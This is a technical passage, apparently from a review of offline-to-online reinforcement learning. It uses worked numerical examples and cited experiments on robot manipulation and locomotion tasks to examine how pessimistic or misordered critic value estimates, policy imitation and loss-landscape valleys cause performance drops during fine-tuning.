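Training logs provide further evidence if the team records the critic's average prediction on a fixed set of transitions. Values that grow faster and faster suggest divergence, and Yue and colleagues showed that a collapse can sometimes be predicted from the pattern of updates. A slow drift can matter just as much, because small increases can add up to a large change. In the earlier example with a reward of 1 at every step and γ = 0.985, the estimate reached 3.9 after four rounds of bootstrapping, and the fifth round would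 add only 0.94. Since each later increase is 0.985 times the one before, the fifth and later increases add up to 0.94/0.015 ≈ 63, nearly all of the true value of 66.7.

A stable average doesn't show that the value estimates are accurate either, because a pessimistic critic's estimates can settle far below the true returns. These checks are easy enough to run routinely, but they are much better at finding certain faults than at ruling faults out.

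### Actions the data do not contain

Suppose the operators always lifted the cup slowly, and the auditor wants to know the value of flinging it at the shelf. The recordings would be the same whether flinging earns 10 or −10. Any method that uses only these recordings must give the same estimate in both cases, so in at least one case it will be wrong by 10 or more, no matter how many slow lifts are recorded.

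Fujimoto and colleagues draw the same conclusion about diagnostics. If the dataset lacks even one transition that the policy could reach, a critic can have zero Bellman error on the data and arbitrarily large value errors, so every metric calculated from such data fails in some cases.

Missing actions can also make the values of recorded actions uncertain, because an action's value includes all the rewards that follow it. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, and the data determine every reward for the policy's first 50 steps. If the policy then enters a part of the task with no recordings, the later rewards could add anything from 0 to 0.99^50 × 100 ≈ 60.5 to the return at the start.

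Extra assumptions can narrow the range. We may reasonably assume that lifting the cup slightly faster has almost the same result as lifting it slowly, but the same assumption is implausible for throwing it. A physical model of the arm and the cup could provide the missing outcomes, if the model is right. FQE relies on this kind of assumption whenever its network generalises to an unrecorded action. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a round of FQE reduces the largest error on the data if the values it uses as targets are already accurate enough. Logged data alone can't confirm that condition when the targets involve actions outside the data.

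The auditor can at least measure how much relevant data there is. One measure is the effective sample size, which applies when transitions have weights w that match them to the policy's behaviour:

effective sample size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

If 10 out of 1,000 transitions each have a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 0, the effective sample size is 1,000²/100,000 = 10. Van der Laan and colleagues discarded any set of weights whose effective sample size was below 5% of the number of transitions. A high effective sample size doesn't guarantee that the data cover every state the policy would visit, because states missing from the data have no weight. The auditor also has to check how often the policy's actions fall outside the recorded range, and report a range of possible values for those actions instead of a single estimate.

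The coverage an audit needs depends on how the critic will be used. If the critic is used to stop the agent when predicted value is low, the audit needs data on the states the deployed policy will visit and what happens after them. If it is used to choose among candidate actions, the audit also needs data on the actions the agent would reject. If it is used for fine-tuning, the relevant actions include those that later versions of the policy will try, which nobody knows before training starts.

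## What happens to a wrong value function when fine-tuning begins?

When fine-tuning begins, the critic guides the policy's updates again, so an error that had no effect on the evaluation score can now lower it.

In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) distinguish two outcomes. Unlearning is a drop in performance at the start of fine-tuning, from which the agent may recover. In forgetting, the agent loses its pretrained behaviour so thoroughly that further training can hardly restore it.

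### When all the values are too low

In the earlier three-action example, critic B's estimates were all 50 too low but in the right order, so the agent took the first action and scored 10.

Suppose that during fine-tuning the agent occasionally tries another action, and each update moves the estimate for the chosen action halfway to the return it earned. If the agent tries the third action and earns 2, the estimate for that action moves from −48 to −48 + 0.5 × (2 + 48) = −23. This is still far too low, but it is higher than the best action's estimate of −40, so the policy switches to the worst action and the score falls from 10 to 2.

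| | First action | Second action | Third action | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True return | 10 | 8 | 2 | First |
| Critic B before fine-tuning | −40 | −42 | −48 | First |
| After one try of the third action | −40 | −42 | −23 | Third |
| After five tries of the third action | −40 | −42 | 0.4 | Third |
| After one further try of the first action | −15 | −42 | 0.4 | Third |
| After three further tries of the first action | 3.75 | −42 | 0.4 | First |

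More experience with the third action makes things worse, because its estimate keeps rising towards 2. The agent recovers once exploration has led it to try the first action three times, because that action's estimate is then 3.75, which the third action's estimate can never reach. By then, the estimates for the first and third actions are much closer to the true scale, while the second action still has its old estimate of −42.

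The offset of 50 was harmless as long as all three actions had it. The damage came from correcting one action's value before the others. If the agent had taken the first action three times before trying the third, it would never have switched. A pretrained agent mostly takes the action it prefers, so in a problem this small it would usually be safe. But a robot arm has a continuous range of movements and may visit a particular state only once, so the critic will correct its estimates for some poor movements before it corrects those for the good ones.

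The example has only one decision, so its target is the full return. In a long episode with bootstrapping, a uniform error almost cancels between the prediction and the target at ordinary steps and appears in full only at the last step, as in the earlier Bellman error example. Corrections therefore begin at the ends of episodes and work backwards. Until they reach the earliest steps, some of the critic's values are on the new scale and others on the old one.

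### CQL on a pick-and-place task

Nakamoto and colleagues proposed this explanation after studying the pick-and-place task described earlier, on which four pretrained agents all started at about 50% success.

From there, IQL, TD3+BC and AWAC (a method that imitates recorded actions with high estimated advantages) improved slowly. CQL's success rate fell, and the agent needed a large amount of new experience to get back to its starting level, but it then kept improving. In the paper's main results for this task, CQL reached 97% after 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, compared with 81% for IQL and 73% for AWAC.

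CQL's very low Q-values rose sharply when fine-tuning began, and the success rate recovered while their range moved to match the true range. Nakamoto and colleagues conclude that actions much worse than the pretrained policy's had looked attractive because the rewards observed for those actions exceeded the critic's very low estimates.

The timing fits that explanation but doesn't establish it, because new experience changes the policy and the critic together. Later experiments have tested it more directly, including one in which Dong and colleagues compared pretrained and random critics.

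Nakamoto and colleagues also changed the data, which is stronger evidence than the timing. CQL unlearned at first on simulated kitchen tasks and on tasks for a five-fingered robot hand, but not on the standard AntMaze datasets, which cover the maze well. They then built a narrow AntMaze dataset with a scripted controller that walked from one fixed starting point to one fixed goal. On this dataset, CQL's values were much too low. When fine-tuning began, the values rose as performance dropped, and performance never recovered. With a diverse dataset from a maze of the same size, the values needed almost no correction and there was no such drop. Narrow data could also harm fine-tuning in other ways, such as by giving the policy less experience of the maze, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the critic's scale.

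A method whose performance drops early can still do better than others over the whole of fine-tuning. Nakamoto and colleagues calculated each method's average shortfall from the best possible performance during fine-tuning, on a scale where 1 is the worst result. On the pick-and-place task, CQL's shortfall was 0.15 despite its early drop, compared with 0.32 for IQL and 0.38 for AWAC. A team might accept such a drop when fine-tuning in a simulator, but perhaps not on a robot already at work.

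### How low values spread

Nakamoto and colleagues fine-tuned the agent on a mix of old and new data. Zhou and colleagues studied fine-tuning on only the agent's new experience. This uses fewer computing resources when the old dataset is large, and is how developers usually fine-tune other kinds of machine-learning models.

One of their tests used kitchen-partial, a task in which a simulated robot arm has to complete four subtasks in a kitchen. When training continued on the old data, CQL, IQL and Cal-QL all worked as intended. Without the old data, the success rates of CQL and IQL fell to nearly 0% at the start of fine-tuning and didn't recover. Cal-QL's success rate also dropped but recovered with more training. It then struggled to improve on its pretrained performance.

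To find out why, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Cal-QL with 0%, 5%, 10% or 25% old data in each training batch. The less old data they used, the further the critic's average value on the old data drifted and the larger its temporal-difference (TD) error there became. The TD error on the new data stayed small in every case, so an engineer who monitored only the error on the training batches would have seen nothing wrong in the run without old data. Detecting the problem required testing the critic on old transitions that the agent no longer trained on.

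The values on new experience were also too low. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a "downward spiral" that begins with the first new episodes. When the agent reaches a state outside the old data, the critic's target for the previous step includes one of the low values left by pessimistic pretraining, which lowers the estimate for that step too.

Suppose the robot arm's first movement differs slightly from the recorded one, and the cup ends up in an unfamiliar position. The policy's next movement would earn 7 from there, but pessimistic training has pushed the critic's estimate down to −20. The correct target for the first movement is −1 + 0.9 × 7 = 5.3, but the critic trains towards −1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −19. If it reaches −19, the TD error on this transition is zero, so the error on new data can be small while the values are badly wrong. A step that leads to this one would get a target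 of −1 + 0.9 × (−19) = −18.1, and so on back to the start of the episode.

In this example, each target is slightly higher than the estimate it came from, so bootstrapping can spread the low value but can't lower it further, and a continuing fall must have another cause. Zhou and colleagues point to the pessimism penalty, which CQL and Cal-QL keep applying during fine-tuning. After only a few new episodes, almost every action is missing from the new data, so the penalty keeps lowering the values of actions the agent hasn't tried. The network's generalisation can also contribute, as described earlier in the discussion of stability.

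This account fits CQL and Cal-QL better than IQL, which has no such penalty. Yet IQL's values also fell at the start of fine-tuning in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. For IQL, the low targets would have to come from how its value network extrapolates to unfamiliar states, and nothing in the method forces those extrapolated values to be low.

The results also show a limit of Nakamoto and colleagues' definition of calibration. Cal-QL is designed to keep its values above a floor for states in the dataset. It does not do this for states the agent first reaches during fine-tuning, and those states supply the first low targets.

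In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) later observed the same pattern, with varying severity. They pretrained agents with Cal-QL and fine-tuned them with SAC, using either no old data or equal parts old and new. In a task where the pretrained policy earned less than the average recording, fine-tuning without old data drove the TD loss (the average squared TD error) on the old data above 1,000 within the first 100,000 steps, and the Q-values diverged. In a task where the pretrained policy earned more than the average recording, the loss peaked near 100 and the Q-values on old data didn't diverge. The two losses are only roughly comparable because squared error depends on the scale of a task's rewards.

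A growing error on old data isn't necessarily harmful. The AntMaze recordings cover almost the entire maze, but fine-tuning rewards the agent for reaching a single goal. Zhou and colleagues point out that the agent can safely forget what it learned about irrelevant parts of the maze. The error becomes a problem if the agent still visits the states where it occurs, or if the network's estimates for those states affect its estimates elsewhere.

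### Unlearning or forgetting?

An agent can score badly early in fine-tuning even if it has kept most of its pretrained behaviour. Suppose a grasp succeeds only if the gripper closes within a centimetre of the right place. If fine-tuning shifts the gripper by two centimetres, the success rate can fall from nearly 100% to 0% although the policy has hardly changed, and a small shift back would restore it. Zhou and colleagues argue that because rewards can be this sensitive to small changes in the policy, any method that fine-tunes without old data will cause an initial drop on at least some tasks or datasets.

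Zhou and colleagues measured how far the networks had moved using the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Over the first 50,000 steps without old data, the critics in CQL and Cal-QL usually moved far from their pretrained versions. Zhou and colleagues' own method also lost performance at first, but its policy stayed close to the pretrained one in the states the agent visited, and its score recovered much faster.

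Which label applies can also depend on how long the experiment runs. In the 2025 paper *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL*, IQL lowered the policy's performance on most of the simulated locomotion tasks. When the fine-tuning run on Hopper was extended to a million steps, performance dropped sharply at the beginning but later recovered and finished above its starting level, so a shorter run could have recorded only the drop.

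Other agents recover much sooner. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how long a method that also learns a model of the environment took to regain its pre-fine-tuning performance. The median over 24 runs was 12,000 steps, and every run recovered within 38,000.

Keeping the old data doesn't guarantee recovery. In one of Nakamoto and colleagues' tasks, a simulated hand has to turn a pen to a target position. CQL's success rate fell from 55% before fine-tuning to 13% after 300,000 further steps, even though the agent kept training on the old data. IQL's rose from 88% to 92% on the same task.

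### When the values are too high

Suppose critic B had been 50 too high instead of 50 too low, with estimates of 60, 58 and 52. The agent takes the first action, earns 10, and moves that action's estimate halfway to the reward, from 60 to 35. The second action now has the highest estimate, so the agent tries it, earns 8, and lowers its estimate from 58 to 33. The agent then tries the third action, earns 2, and lowers its estimate from 52 to 27.

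If the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, it makes 14 such tries, including three of the worst action, before it settles on the first action for good. It needs no deliberate exploration, because it tries the actions it overestimates, and that experience corrects the estimates. If the estimates were too low, the agent could stay with the third action indefinitely unless something made it try the others.

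The agent still scores lower while it tries the overrated actions and corrects its estimates of them. Bootstrapping can delay this correction or, in the unstable cases described earlier, make the estimates grow instead of shrink.

Zhang and colleagues took agents pretrained with CQL, TD3+BC and EDAC on 12 datasets, four for each of three simulated locomotion tasks, and continued training them with interaction. All three methods scored well after pretraining but improved slowly during fine-tuning. In the earlier comparison with SAC, CQL and TD3+BC usually overestimated values and EDAC underestimated them. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this comparison that very high estimates can make the values break down during fine-tuning, while very low ones slow the agent's progress.

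These measurements link inaccurate critics to slow fine-tuning, but they do not show that the critic is the cause. SAC learned its values from its own behaviour, so its critic had an advantage on the states and actions its policy visits. The offline agents were also trained with different objectives from SAC's, and pessimism or imitation can slow fine-tuning even if an agent's values are accurate.

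Fine-tuning also makes the value function's error harder to measure, because the policy keeps changing. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracked the bias of TD3's critic by comparing it with the value function of a separate TD3 agent trained to near-optimal performance. This keeps the reference fixed, but the gap includes both the critic's errors and the difference between the two policies' true returns.

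### When the order is wrong

A critic can mislead the policy even if its values are right on average. Suppose the policy in the three-action example takes the first action 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The actions' true values are 10, 8 and 2, so the policy's true expected return is 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 9. A new critic, D, assigns the actions values of 9, 8 and 10. Weighted by the same probabilities, these also average 0.8 × 9 + 0.1 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 9.

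| | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the policy takes it | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| True return | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| True advantage | +1 | −1 | −7 |
| Critic D's estimate | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Critic D's advantage | 0 | −1 | +1 |

Critic D has no average bias over the policy's actions, so it predicts the state's value exactly. But the actor's update depends on the advantages, and critic D gives a positive advantage only to the third action, which is the worst. The update therefore makes that action more likely. Shifting all of critic D's values up or down wouldn't change the advantages, so a repair that only fixes the scale can't help here.

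The amount of harm depends on whether the critic learns faster than the policy. If the agent takes the third action and earns 2, a half-step update lowers its estimate from 10 to 6, which removes the false advantage. If the policy updates many times before this correction, it may already favour the third action. In a longer task, the target also includes an estimate for the next state. If that estimate is too high as well, trying the action may not reveal the mistake.

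Zhang and colleagues offer this as one reason fine-tuning was slow and unstable. They base this on the low Kendall's τ scores reported earlier, which are only indirect evidence of how the critics rank actions within a state.

A critic's τ can also rise because the policy has changed, since a different policy visits different states and has different true returns. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by repeating the measurement with similar, fixed policies. Their changes to the critic's training still generally improved τ, which suggests that the critics themselves had become better at ranking.

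### When the policy is allowed to move further from the data

A policy can avoid the actions its critic overrates as long as imitation or pessimism keeps it close to the recorded data. Loosening these constraints should speed up fine-tuning if the critic is accurate, but make the policy worse if it isn't.

On the pick-and-place task, IQL had improved slowly but steadily, without CQL's initial drop. When Nakamoto and colleagues made IQL's policy updates more aggressive, it often lost its pretrained behaviour much as CQL had. They conclude that the policy had found unfamiliar actions whose estimated values were too high. The constraint on policy updates had slowed IQL's improvement, but it had also protected the agent from the critic's errors.

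Zhang and colleagues removed the constraints from all three of their methods during fine-tuning. Without its imitation term, TD3+BC ended up performing significantly worse than when fine-tuning began. CQL and EDAC still improved, but slowly.

Removing CQL's penalty had a more extreme effect in some of Nakamoto and colleagues' tests. They pretrained agents with CQL, then fine-tuned them on a mixture of old and new data, either keeping the penalty or switching to ordinary SAC. The table shows the agents' average scores, out of 100, before and after fine-tuning.

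| Task | Penalty kept | Penalty removed |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen-partial | 71 → 75 | 71 → 0 |
| Kitchen-mixed | 56 → 50 | 59 → 1 |
| AntMaze, medium | 62 → 98 | 67 → 98 |
| AntMaze, large | 34 → 76 | 21 → 0 |

On kitchen-partial, both versions started with the same score, but one fell to zero while the other improved slightly. In the medium maze, removing the penalty made no difference to the final score. The comparison doesn't establish whether the failures came from values that were too high, too low or in the wrong order, because the penalty affects all three. Switching to SAC doesn't always cause a collapse, either. Zhou and colleagues successfully used SAC to fine-tune agents pretrained with Cal-QL, after collecting 5,000 steps of new experience with the pretrained policy frozen and making other changes to the training.

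## Is the critic really what causes the drop?

An agent's value estimates often change sharply just as its score falls, but this timing alone doesn't show that wrong values cause the fall. A worse policy can also cause wrong values, because it visits unfamiliar states that can make the critic's estimates less accurate.

The most direct test would be to give the same pretrained policy an accurate critic, estimated from many rollouts, and check whether the drop disappears. Several teams have run an easier comparison, replacing the pretrained critic with an untrained one. This tests whether the pretrained critic's errors do more harm than having no information about values.

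### Same policy, different critic

Dong and colleagues ran this comparison on six simulated robot tasks. In three of them, the arm lifts a block, moves a can into a bin or fits a nut over a square peg, and gets a reward only for finishing. In the others, it arranges cubes, operates objects such as drawers and windows, or solves a puzzle with lights. They trained a policy by imitation, then fine-tuned it starting with either a critic trained on the same recordings by temporal-difference learning or a randomly initialised critic.

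The pretrained critic gave little or no benefit. On some tasks it sped up learning slightly at first, but agents with and without it ended up performing similarly. On several others, it slowed learning. The results were much the same with 20 updates per environment step instead of one, and with a second fine-tuning algorithm.

The main experiment's design made a near tie likely, because a bad critic could pick a poor candidate action but couldn't move the policy far from its pretrained behaviour. The algorithm, EXPO, keeps training the main policy by imitation and lets a second network adjust each proposed action by at most 0.1 in either direction. Half of every training batch also came from the old data.

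The recordings also gave the critic little to learn from. Each task had only 10 to 100 demonstrations, and those for the block, can and peg tasks were all successful. A critic that has seen only successes has little basis for predicting which actions lead to failure. The experiment is therefore good evidence that pretraining a critic on a few expert demonstrations can be a waste of effort, but weaker evidence about critics trained on large, mixed datasets or about methods that let the critic change the policy freely.

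Dong and colleagues' explanation is the mismatch described earlier, in which the critic learns the returns of the pretrained policy rather than those of the better one. They support it with the preference test on a nearly perfect policy. That policy's critic had preferences close to, but not the same as, the average preferences of ten critics from successful agents.

This doesn't explain the lack of benefit well. If the two sets of preferences are close, a pretrained critic should start near where it needs to end. The narrow data described earlier is a better explanation, because it leaves a critic unable to tell actions apart.

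As noted earlier, Dong and colleagues couldn't improve the critic's preferences with stored data alone. They tried three methods:

- training EXPO's adjustment network on the stored data, so that the critic's targets used improved actions
- training a separate policy to choose high-valued actions while staying close to the pretrained one
- moving the pretrained policy's actions directly in whichever direction raised the critic's estimate.

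None of the three improved fine-tuning either. All of them use the critic's existing estimates to search for better actions, and the stored data contain no outcomes that could correct those estimates for untried actions.

Their final method, initialization via policy ensemble (IPE), collects such outcomes. It trains several more policies on the same recordings, with different random seeds or subsets of the data, then runs every policy in the environment and adds the resulting experience to the fine-tuning data. The policies imitate the same behaviour but choose slightly different actions, so the critic learns from the outcomes of several actions in similar states. Depending on the task, the team added 20 to 200 episodes, of which 10% to 30% were failures.

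With IPE, fine-tuning performance was on average 1.26 times as high as with the ordinary pretrained critic, over three runs per setting. Using more policies generally helped even when the total number of episodes was fixed, and five extra policies worked best. This supports the idea that the critic lacked information about alternatives. But the adjustment network also trains on the extra episodes, so the gain may not come only from a better critic. Unlike ordinary offline pretraining, IPE also needs access to the environment before fine-tuning starts.

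### Pretraining only the policy

*Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* made a broader comparison, with four algorithms on 28 simulated manipulation tasks and five runs each. The conventional agents trained both the policy and the critic on stored data for a million steps. The critic-free agents trained only the policy, by imitation, and were then given a new critic, which usually trained on the stored data for 10,000 steps before fine-tuning.

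For three of the algorithms, removing the critic from pretraining also changes the policy, because the conventional versions use the critic to improve the policy during pretraining. The critic-free agents often started fine-tuning with much lower scores. On one task with drawers and windows, the conventional version of QCFQL started at 100% success and the critic-free version at 16%, though both finished at 100%. A team could accept the lower start if it only cares about the final score, but probably not if it deploys the agent on the first day of fine-tuning.

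The fourth algorithm, QC, gives a cleaner test because its policy always learns by imitation alone, and the critic only chooses the highest-valued of the policy's 16 to 64 proposals. The table shows the average final success rate in each group of tasks.

| Tasks | Pretrained critic | Fresh critic |
|---|---|---|
| Arranging two cubes | 98% | 99% |
| Arranging three cubes | 62% | 70% |
| Arranging four cubes | 73% | 72% |
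| Light puzzle | 40% | 66% |
| Drawers, windows and other objects | 100% | 100% |
| Lifting, can and peg tasks | 97% | 97% |

Replacing the pretrained critic with a fresh one raised the average success rate across all 28 tasks from 77% to 83%, and the light puzzle accounted for more than three-quarters of the gain. On one puzzle task, success stayed at 1% with the pretrained critic but reached 85% with the fresh one. The largest loss was on a four-cube task, where success fell from 90% to 72%. So pretrained critics sometimes do serious harm, but in most of these tasks the choice of critic made little difference.

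The harm might also come from long training itself, since a network trained for a long time on one dataset can become harder to retrain even if its current outputs are fine. Another of the paper's experiments helps separate this explanation from inherited errors by varying how long the fresh critic trained on stored data before fine-tuning, from zero to 100,000 steps. When the policy only imitated the data during this period, longer training lowered the critic's average values and made later fine-tuning worse. When the critic was also allowed to improve the policy, the length hardly mattered. If long training were harmful in itself, it should have caused problems in both cases, so the results suggest that low values were to blame. The experiment only tested this up to 100,000 steps, a tenth of the length of ordinary pretraining.

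The paper also includes a small example in which only the critic's starting point differs. The example has 16 states, including a bad ending with a reward of −8 and a good one with a reward of 12. The stored data come from a policy that nearly always heads for the bad ending. One critic trains on these data for 500 updates, while the other keeps its random starting weights. Both then train for 500 updates on the same new experience, which comes mostly from a near-optimal policy. The critic that started from random weights has the smaller value error throughout this second stage.

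This example shows that a misleading start can be worse than a random one, and that the effect can outlast hundreds of corrections. But the experiment used data chosen to point the wrong way and kept the policy frozen during the second stage, so it measures how long a value error lasts, not whether the error lowers an agent's score.

### A case where the pretrained critic helped

Zhou and colleagues found that a pretrained critic could be useful, although their experiments had linked its low values to forgetting. They tested this with warm-start RL (WSRL), their method of fine-tuning without old data after a warm-up with the frozen policy. They replaced either the pretrained policy or critic with a random network and compared each version with the full method.

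On the kitchen tasks, the agent did much better with the pretrained policy than without it. The pretrained critic made learning faster in AntMaze but added nothing in some other domains. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because the AntMaze recordings cover much more of the task than the kitchen or robot-hand recordings, so the critic learned more from them. They didn't vary the coverage within a single domain, so other differences between the tasks could also explain the result.

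These studies agree that a fresh critic is often good enough, but they disagree about whether a pretrained one helps or hurts. They differ in their data, how strongly the critic influences the policy, and whether the agent still trains on old experience. A sensible reading is that a pretrained critic can contain both useful information and harmful errors, and that the balance depends on the task.

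An untrained critic is wrong about nearly every value, so a large value error can't be enough to ruin fine-tuning. The direction of the error may matter more. An untrained critic usually outputs values near zero, and rewards in the cube and puzzle tasks are zero or negative, so it usually overestimates most actions. As in the earlier three-action example, an agent can correct an overestimate by trying the action, but it may not try an action it underestimates. On a three-cube task, *Critic-Free Pretraining* found that the fresh critic's average value rose quickly during fine-tuning while the pretrained critic's stayed low. Neither that paper nor Dong and colleagues tested whether the direction of the error caused the difference.

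### Low-reward regions between two good policies

The drop could also come from the path the policy takes during fine-tuning. Suppose a robot can steer a cup around an obstacle by turning 30 degrees left, for a reward of 7, or 30 degrees right, for a reward of 9. If training gradually changes the angle from left to right, the angle will pass through 0 degrees and the robot will hit the obstacle. Performance therefore drops on the way from one good policy to another, because most of the policies in between are bad.

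de Lara and Shkurti (2026), in *SMAC*, looked for such regions in trained agents. They pretrained agents with several offline methods, fine-tuned them with SAC, and then built policies from weighted averages of the old and new network parameters:

θ(t) = (1 − t) × θ_pretrained + t × θ_fine-tuned

The policy is the pretrained one at t = 0 and the fine-tuned one at t = 1. Running the policies in between shows whether the return rises steadily along the line or drops and then recovers.

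On a kitchen task and a door-opening task, all the standard methods tested had a valley and lost performance when fine-tuning began. On hopper, three of the four methods had neither a valley nor an initial drop. These agents had kept training on the old data, which made up half of each batch, and had collected 5,000 steps of experience with the pretrained policy. So an agent can lose performance even with both precautions.

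In a separate experiment, de Lara and Shkurti tested whether more data would solve the problem. They collected datasets of increasing size in two environments, using a policy that succeeded 70% of the time. Even when a dataset was large enough for offline training to produce an optimal policy, fine-tuning quickly destroyed what the agent had learned. This is evidence against the idea that the cause is simply a shortage of data. Value errors could still be the cause, since a larger dataset from one policy can still contain few examples of the actions the agent will try during fine-tuning.

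The valley evidence has limits too. De Lara and Shkurti acknowledge that training rarely follows a straight line through parameter space. They also plotted the actual training paths in two dimensions, and the SAC paths again passed through low-reward regions, but such plots can distort the distances between points. They drew each straight line only after fine-tuning had finished, so a valley could be a sign that the policy had moved a long way, whatever the cause.

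The valley doesn't explain why the policy enters it, either. If every update followed the slope of the true return in small enough steps, the robot that turns left would stay on the left, because turning less sharply would lower its return. The policy could enter the valley because the critic has the wrong slope, because an update is too large, or because the objective isn't return alone, as with SAC's bonus for random behaviour. So an error in the critic may start the drop, while the valley may determine how much return the agent loses.

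De Lara and Shkurti's repair, score-matched actor-critic (SMAC), works on the critic's slope. For each state and action, ∇_a Q(s, a) is the direction in which changing the action raises the critic's estimate fastest. Similarly, ∇_a log p(a|s) is the direction in which the action becomes more typical of high-return recordings. When SAC has found its optimal policy, the slope of Q and the slope of that policy's log-probability are proportional. SMAC encourages a similar pattern during pretraining by adding a penalty to the critic's loss:

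average of ‖∇_a Q(s, a) − α(s) ∇_a log p(a|s)‖²

where α(s) is a scale that the method learns for each state. If successful recordings close the gripper at 5 centimetres, for example, the critic's values should slope back towards 5 from both 4 and 6. Unlike CQL's penalty, this gives the policy a direction to follow outside the data.

SMAC agents had no initial drop on any of six tasks when fine-tuned with SAC or TD3. On four of the tasks, their total shortfall during fine-tuning was 34% to 58% lower than the best competing method's, and on the other two they came second and third. SMAC needs an extra generative model to estimate ∇_a log p(a|s), so pretraining takes about twice as long as with Cal-QL and three times as long as with IQL.

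Because the main change is to the critic's training, this result supports a causal role for the critic. It also suggests that the critic's local comparisons of actions matter, as well as the scale of its values. The test doesn't completely isolate the critic's effect, because SMAC also produces a different pretrained policy and uses a different optimiser, Muon. Replacing Muon with the standard optimiser weakened SMAC, but adding Muon to the other methods didn't make them as stable as SMAC, so the optimiser explains only part of the benefit.

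### Imitation that erodes the policy

The policy's own training can also make it worse. Many agents keep imitating recorded actions during fine-tuning, which is supposed to hold them close to sensible behaviour. But if developers have removed the old data, the agent has only its own recent actions to imitate.

*Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) studies this question in agents that contain a flow model, a network that turns random noise into plausible actions. Unlike a simple policy with a single preferred action, a flow model can propose both a left and a right turn around an obstacle. The critic either picks from these proposals or trains a faster policy that stays close to them. Islam and colleagues removed the old data and compared agents whose flow model stayed frozen with agents whose flow model kept imitating new experience, while the critic kept learning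 in both.

Freezing the flow model improved fine-tuning for all three algorithms they tested, across 35 tasks with three runs each. Making the imitation term ten times weaker or ten times stronger didn't prevent the collapse. They also tried stopping imitation at different points during a million steps of fine-tuning, with these final success rates:

| When imitation stopped | Arranging two cubes | Ant soccer |
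|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 85% | 71% |
| After 200,000 steps | 71% | 49% |
| After 500,000 steps | 53% | 50% |
| After 800,000 steps | 61% | 51% |
| Never | 40% | 19% |

Stopping late was better than never stopping, but stopping immediately was best. The agents in each comparison started with the same pretrained critic, so the critic's pretraining errors can't explain why one agent collapsed and the other improved. Because the experiment changed the policy's training, it is strong evidence that the policy can cause a drop.

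The critic did get worse, but apparently because the imitating flow model had got worse first. Within the first 100,000 steps, the flow model became much less accurate at reproducing old actions that Islam and colleagues had set aside for testing. It then proposed a narrower range of actions, and the agent explored less of the environment. With less varied experience to learn from, the critic gradually lost its ability to distinguish the best fifth of recorded episodes from the worst fifth. An engineer who looked only at the critic could easily have mistaken its decline for the original fault.

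Islam and colleagues also checked whether the optimiser caused the drop, since it carries over running statistics from pretraining. After they cleared those statistics, all six configurations that kept imitating without old data still finished at 0%.

The results don't rule out the critic as a cause, and the paper presents the two explanations as complementary. Collecting 25,000 steps with the pretrained agent before fine-tuning prevented the worst collapse even when imitation continued, although freezing still gave better results. Freezing also limits how far a critic's mistakes can move the agent, because every action must come from the flow model or stay near it. When that link was removed from one algorithm, so that its policy learned only from the critic, performance fell to zero.

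Stopping imitation didn't help agents with a simpler policy either. Islam and colleagues replaced the flow model in one algorithm with a Gaussian policy, which has a single peak in each state, and the agent failed to learn during fine-tuning. ReBRAC, an offline method that also uses this kind of policy, collapsed without old data whether or not imitation continued. These failures could come from the policy's limited range of actions or from its direct dependence on the critic, and the experiments don't fully separate these two causes.

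### Whether the policy or the data is better

The best way to fine-tune may also depend on how well pretraining worked. In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li and colleagues compare the pretrained policy's average return with the dataset's. If the policy's return is higher, they predict that fine-tuning should protect the policy, for example by first collecting experience with it. If the dataset's return is higher, fine-tuning should keep using the old data. If the two are similar, both approaches should work about equally well.

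Tests of these predictions covered 21 combinations of task and dataset, each with three pretraining methods, for a total of 63 cases with ten runs per case. Each case compared the best method that protects the policy with the best method that reuses the data.

| Result of fine-tuning | Policy better than data | About equal | Policy worse than data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the policy worked better | 24 | 2 | 1 |
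| No clear difference | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Reusing the data worked better | 2 | 4 | 19 |

The framework's prediction was right in 45 of the 63 cases (71%), and the opposite approach was better in only three. Always predicting that protecting the policy works better, which was the most common result, would have been right in 27 cases (43%). The framework was least accurate when the policy and data had similar returns. It was right in two of those eight cases, although most of the differences in them were small.

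Part of this pattern could still come from the critic. If a policy earns less than the data it learned from, pretraining has missed something in the data, and the critic may have missed it too. Keeping the old data gives the policy and the critic another chance to learn it. In 13 of the 23 cases where the policy was worse than the data, the agent did better if the developers reset its networks to random values and trained on old and new data together. This suggests that pretraining had left little worth keeping. But a full reset replaces both the policy and the critic, so it can't show which one was the problem.

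The comparison also shows why a critic's estimates are a poor substitute for measured returns. When Li and colleagues sorted the cases using learned Q-values instead, accuracy fell to 51% and the share of opposite results rose from 5% to 30%. A developer using this framework should therefore run the policy and measure its score.

### How long the agent has to recover

Fine-tuning can look like a failure in a short experiment and a success in a longer one. Suppose an agent's score falls from 80 to 40 as soon as fine-tuning begins, then rises by 20 every 100,000 steps. Fine-tuning looks harmful after 100,000 steps, when the score is 60, but useful after 300,000, when it is 100. The average score over those 300,000 steps is 70, so the agent would have scored higher over that period if its policy had stayed the same.

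The extended hopper run described earlier, from *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL*, followed a similar course. It lasted a million steps, while one of the study's standard schedules allows only 400,000 for fine-tuning.

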